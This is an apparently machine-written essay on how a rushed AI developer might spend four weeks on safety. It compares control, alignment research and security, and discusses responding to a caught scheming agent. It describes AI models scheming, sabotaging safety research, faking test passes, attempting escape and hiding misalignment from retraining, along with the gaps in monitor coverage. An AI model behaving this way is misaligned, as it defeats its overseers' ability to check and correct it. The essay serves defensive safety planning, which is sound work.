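One word can cover very different risks. Anthropic's estimate rose tenfold in six months if "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%, but it rose by only half if they meant 2% and 3%. Changes in Anthropic's speed-up are easier to follow because the estimates thezvi collects are numerical. They rise from at least 1.5 times in one Anthropic system card to about 1.7 in another, and then to about 1.9 when newer internal models are included.

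Two assessors could agree that a risk is "low" and mean figures ten times apart. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method in its review of the misalignment section but affirmed that risk is low. METR also accepted "low" for automated research despite its doubts about the early-warning threshold.

Small differences in how readers interpret wording matter most for safeguards. A reader who takes "likely to be mitigated" to mean 95% will expect 5% of the harm to get through, while one who takes it to mean 70% will expect 30%, six times as much.

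Verbal claims are also hard to combine. Anthropic supports its view that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence. It says two of them make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that, starting from even odds, each of the first two alone would lower the probability to 20%, and each of the other two to 40%. Together, the four would lower it to about 3% if they are independent, but it would stay near 20% if they all rest on the same facts. A reader given only the words can't tell which Anthropic intended.

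Risks from separate models also accumulate. If "low" means a 1% risk and a company issues ten such ratings over five years, each for a new and independent risk, the total risk is nearly 10%.

A developer could keep using verbal risk ratings and publish the probability range each one stands for, such as 0.1% to 1% for "low", along with the period and outcome the rating covers. Outsiders could then use the rating in a calculation like the one above and see which assumptions the result depends on.

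## Deciding how to spend the weeks

The rushed control programme in the worked example removes about 3 percentage points of takeover risk. That is a good use of four weeks only if the same people and compute couldn't remove more risk another way. The main alternatives are alignment research, security and waiting. Security means protecting the model weights and research secrets from theft, including by the model itself. Waiting means holding back the next model without a particular plan for the extra time.

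Only management can delay a model, so ten people without authority can't choose to wait. A three-week delay also doesn't make the model safer unless somebody uses the time to improve something.

### Which options compete for the same people

| | Misalignment specialists | Engineers who know the company's systems | Compute | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Some, for red-teaming and difficult alerts | Many | A lot, for monitors | None, unless agents have to wait |
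| Alignment research | Nearly all | Few | A lot, for training experiments | None, but results may take months |
| Security | Few | Many, mostly from the security department | Little | Some, if rebuilding systems halts work |
| Waiting | None | None | None | All of it |

Control and alignment research compete most directly, because both need people who understand how a misaligned AI might behave, and the company has ten of them. *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* argues that such people should switch to control because it is much more tractable. Other organisations already have a lot of experience in stopping insiders from stealing data, for example. A four-week deadline strengthens this argument, since a team can copy a known practice in days but can't predict when it will make a discovery.

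Security competes less with the other options for the ten's time, because a different department does most of the work and management has commercial reasons to pay for it. Measures that keep a foreign spy from copying the weights also make it harder for the model to copy itself out. The ten should therefore ask for security measures and leave others to build them. Security would still compete with connecting the monitor if both need the same engineers.

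### Four plans for a company in a hurry

A 2025 plan for a safety-minded developer, by Josh Clymer of Redwood Research, puts most early safety effort into preparation. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025), Clymer, Duan and colleagues estimate that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, which is a good reason to start early. Four weeks is about 4% of two years, so a rushed developer can finish or switch on what somebody has already started, but can build very little from scratch.

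The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. It sets two thresholds for AI that develops AI. A company reaches the first when giving up its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and it should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute.

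The second threshold is AI that could rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little human help and less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run. By then, the company should be promptly telling its government about any new catastrophic risk, and its security should be able to stop well-resourced attackers and its own models from stealing its software.

These four minimums differ greatly in how hard they are for a rushed developer to meet. Detecting misused compute is a control measure that a small team could at least begin within four weeks. Telling the government takes hardly any staff time, though it needs management's consent. A rushed developer cannot meet the security standard, which Clymer and colleagues expect to take years of concerted effort.

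In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research imagines an AI company with a little more time, which will carry out his plan but won't accept more than a three-month delay. At a minimum, he wants it to secure its weights and ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research isn't successfully scheming. His first layer of measures includes readable model reasoning, monitoring, control, better tests, security and a much deeper understanding of scheming. He puts fundamental alignment research in the second layer because he thinks relying on it is too risky when time is short.

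To keep a model's reasoning readable, Hobbhahn suggests paying up to twice as much for normal uses and five times as much for high-stakes ones, which a rushed developer might refuse to do. He admits that this may be inconsistent with a company that won't pause for more than three months. He also expects monitoring to show faster whether alignment techniques work, so some of the effort would also help alignment research.

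One commenter pointed out that the plan assumes governments won't react in time. A plan that relied on government action would put more effort into demonstrating dangerous capabilities and briefing senior policymakers. At the rushed developer, the ten employees would do this as part of their job of producing evidence that might change minds.

The AI Futures Project's main proposal depends on governments. It would slow research, make AI companies more transparent, and spread power more widely, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI 2040 alignment roadmap is for a leading company with less government help, and it would save most of that company's lead for a pause near handoff.

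In one estimate behind the roadmap, apparently Greenblatt's, the speed-up in safety research equals the speed-up in AI research labour raised to the power of 0.6. If AI triples research labour, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast (3^0.6), and a three-week pause produces about six weeks of safety work. If AI multiplies research labour by 15, the same pause produces about 15 weeks of work.

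This is a good reason for management to save its slack, if control keeps the company safe until the pause. It doesn't apply to a team that has four weeks of calendar time but no slack.

The roadmap also considers dropping control early to leave more resources for making the handoff safe. That could make sense if early models are unlikely to scheme and control uses a lot of resources. Dropping a control programme that uses 1% of compute would free very little.

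These plans differ mostly on timing and on how much they assume a company will sacrifice. None of them gives a company with four weeks much reason to put fundamental alignment research ahead of basic monitoring.

### Wentworth's objection

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth argues that only a small part of the danger comes from scheming by early AI, by which he means systems of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research. He expects most of the danger to come from later, much stronger systems, which he thinks control research isn't meant to handle.

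In the story he considers most typical, a company asks an early AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI isn't scheming, but it produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely test the answer by building a superintelligence, so the company believes it has a solution, goes ahead and loses control. In some variants, the AI flatters the researchers by arguing that their favourite ideas will work. In another, somebody establishes that the AI isn't scheming and wrongly concludes that its research is sound.

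Wentworth thinks the formula's reachable share is small. If it is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the rushed programme cuts takeover risk by about 0.6 percentage points instead of 2.8.

In his reply, Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of control's limits, but didn't accept that control should therefore get less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thinks stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale is robustly useful. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, and expects control to reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models.

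Another reply is that later safety depends on work done by early systems. People may not need to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build trustworthy AIs that are just capable enough to take over safety research and work on aligning their successors. If the early AIs sabotage this work, the later systems will be dangerous too, so preventing sabotage also reduces the later risk. Wentworth would answer that honest but bad research would also leave the later systems dangerous, and that control does nothing to improve such research.

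One commenter illustrated the trade-off between control and alignment research with invented numbers. In the example, early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it doesn't, later AI has a 99% chance of causing one, so the overall chance of survival is 0.9%. Spending a billion dollars on control halves the first risk and raises the chance of survival to 0.95%. Spending it on alignment research instead cuts the second risk to 98% and raises the chance of survival to 1.8%.

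The commenter concluded that control and alignment research are both worth funding, but a team with a fixed budget has to choose. Here, alignment research raises the chance of survival 18 times as much as control does. Even perfect control would raise the chance of survival only to 1%. Control would be the better choice if it still halved the first risk but alignment research cut the second by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

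The disagreement therefore turns partly on facts that people could investigate:

- **How often early AIs scheme.** Wentworth wrote eight months later that he expects such scheming to be unlikely or comparatively easy to fix, that Shlegeris expects the opposite, and that they had never really debated it. METR's early-2026 findings, with much faked success and no known bid for long-term power in real use, fit Wentworth's story somewhat better. More capable models could behave differently.
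- **Whether people can recognise bad safety research.** A company could give its reviewers AI-written research with known errors and count how many they find. If they miss most of them, slop is a serious danger even if no model schemes.
- **How much of the AIs' help goes to safety.** One critic argued that companies will use controlled AIs to speed up capability research at least as much, so safety research won't catch up without a pause. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options.

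The objection is a good reason for the rushed developer not to put all its effort into control, but a weaker reason to skip the most basic measures, because ten people are unlikely to make much progress on aligning superintelligence in four weeks. They can also do some work that helps against both dangers. For example, somebody who checks an AI's safety research for sabotage will also find unintentional mistakes.

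### A catch in week two

Suppose that in the second of the four weeks, monitoring flags an agent working on the next model's safety tests. The agent has changed an experiment so that a failure looks like a pass, and a reviewer can't find any instruction that explains the change. The company can stop using the agent's model, restrict it, retrain it or continue as before.

The right choice depends on how likely the model is to be scheming. The table's figures are invented and show percentage points of added takeover risk. Stopping adds 3 points even if the model isn't scheming, because a more careless rival gains ground. Restricting a scheming model removes two thirds of the risk it poses. Retraining it removes only one third on average, because the model may learn to hide its scheming.

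| Option | Added risk if innocent | Further risk if scheming | Total at a 2% chance of scheming | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 30 | 0.6 | 3 | 15 |
| Restrict | 0.5 | 10 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Retrain, then continue | 1 | 20 | 1.4 | 3 | 11 |
| Stop | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On these figures, the company should continue if the chance of scheming is below 2.5%, restrict the model between 2.5% and 25%, and stop above 25%. If no rival is close and stopping adds only 1 point, it should stop if the chance of scheming is above 5%.

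**Stopping** uses up the remaining slack and removes the company's most useful agents. The company has to stop every copy of the model, and probably other models trained in a similar way, since they may share its aims. *What if getting strong evidence of scheming isn't the end* sets a stricter minimum for a reasonable company. After the first evidence of something as serious as research sabotage in normal use, the company should tell the public and halt nearly all use of models at or above that capability level. Resuming use would depend on an independent third party. Several copies making similar changes, or the agent concealing what it did, could justify stopping.

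**Restricting** the model means keeping it away from safety research, training code and the systems that assign computing jobs, while it continues with less sensitive work. The company loses some output but can reverse the decision within hours. Reasonable suspicion is enough to justify the restriction. Clymer and colleagues recommend an incident response plan that restricts agents when something looks suspicious and shuts them down if necessary. One drawback is that the model may realize it has been caught, and the AI 2040 roadmap advises preventing this if possible.

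**Retraining** might fix the model and let the developer keep using it. OpenAI's training against covert actions cut their measured rate about thirtyfold. However, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about that work, explains that the researchers tested the easier case, in which nobody had told the model to resist the training. A model that is already sabotaging research could be much harder to correct.

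A single catch also gives the company very little to train on. For escape attempts, the essay on continuing after a catch suggests that between 10 and 1,000 examples would probably be enough to deal with most of the risk. Retraining would be easier to justify if the company had many examples and several ways of detecting sabotage, at least one of which it kept out of training. After retraining, it would need to test the model again, which could easily take more than the two weeks left.

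**Continuing** to use the model takes no extra time at first. The same essay gives a rough guess that, when a model has been caught trying to escape, continuing might add one to five times the risk the company had already run. If the model's earlier use carried 2 points of risk, that would be another 2 to 10 points. The essay reserves this option for desperate circumstances. It may also be wrong to keep using a scheming model, since scheming makes it more plausible that the model is unhappy with its situation.

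An innocent explanation would justify continuing. For example, OpenAI's agent that had safety alerts switched off had applied an instruction about Slack messages too broadly. The team can test for a misunderstanding by rerunning the agent from the same point with clearer instructions. If it makes the same change in eight of ten reruns with the original instructions and in none with the clearer ones, a misunderstanding becomes much more likely. The result doesn't prove innocence, because a scheming model might behave well once it suspected a test.

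A sensible first step is therefore to restrict the model the same day, save the full record, spend two or three days on reruns, and recheck the safety research the model has already done. Management can then decide whether to stop, with better evidence and most of the two weeks left.

This works only if the company has agreed on its thresholds beforehand, because during an incident, staff who want to keep the model can find an innocent explanation for almost anything. Hobbhahn recommends preparing responses to different kinds of evidence in advance, and thinks the most important part of a safety culture is that leaders agree on what would make them pause.

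### What to buy first

The team in the budget example has 200 working days and, at 1% of compute, $10 million to spend over four weeks. The allocations below are rough, but they list inexpensive measures with large effects first, so a team that runs out of time will at least have done those.

1. **Someone who can stop a job, at any hour (10 days, no compute).** In the worked example, raising timely response to the well-run level gained more than any other single improvement. The agreement with management should include what to do after a catch.
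2. **Two-person approval for access to the weights (5 days, no compute).** The security department would do the work if the company doesn't already have this. Theft takes only a few actions, so an alert may come too late.
3. **A measurement of coverage (20 days, almost no compute).** The rushed programme's benefit fell from 2.8 points to 0.4 when the monitor covered only a tenth of the systems an AI would use to take over.
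4. **A delayed monitor on those systems (80 days, $6 million).** This pays for a cheaper model to read 30% of the agents' work, starting with training code, model weights and the systems that assign computing jobs. Delayed monitoring is also the measure that colleagues are most likely to accept.
5. **AI sorting of alerts, with planted cases (30 days, $1 million).** If critical systems produce 300 alerts a day and AI closes 95%, 15 are left for people, which one reviewer can handle.
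6. **A short red-team test and a retest (40 days, $1 million).** One specialist found several gaps at Anthropic in three weeks, so a hurried team's new monitor very probably has some too.
7. **A reserve (15 days, $2 million).** The team needs it to investigate a catch. If nothing happens by week four, it should spend the reserve on checking the AI-written safety research that the company relies on most, as a partial answer to Wentworth's objection.
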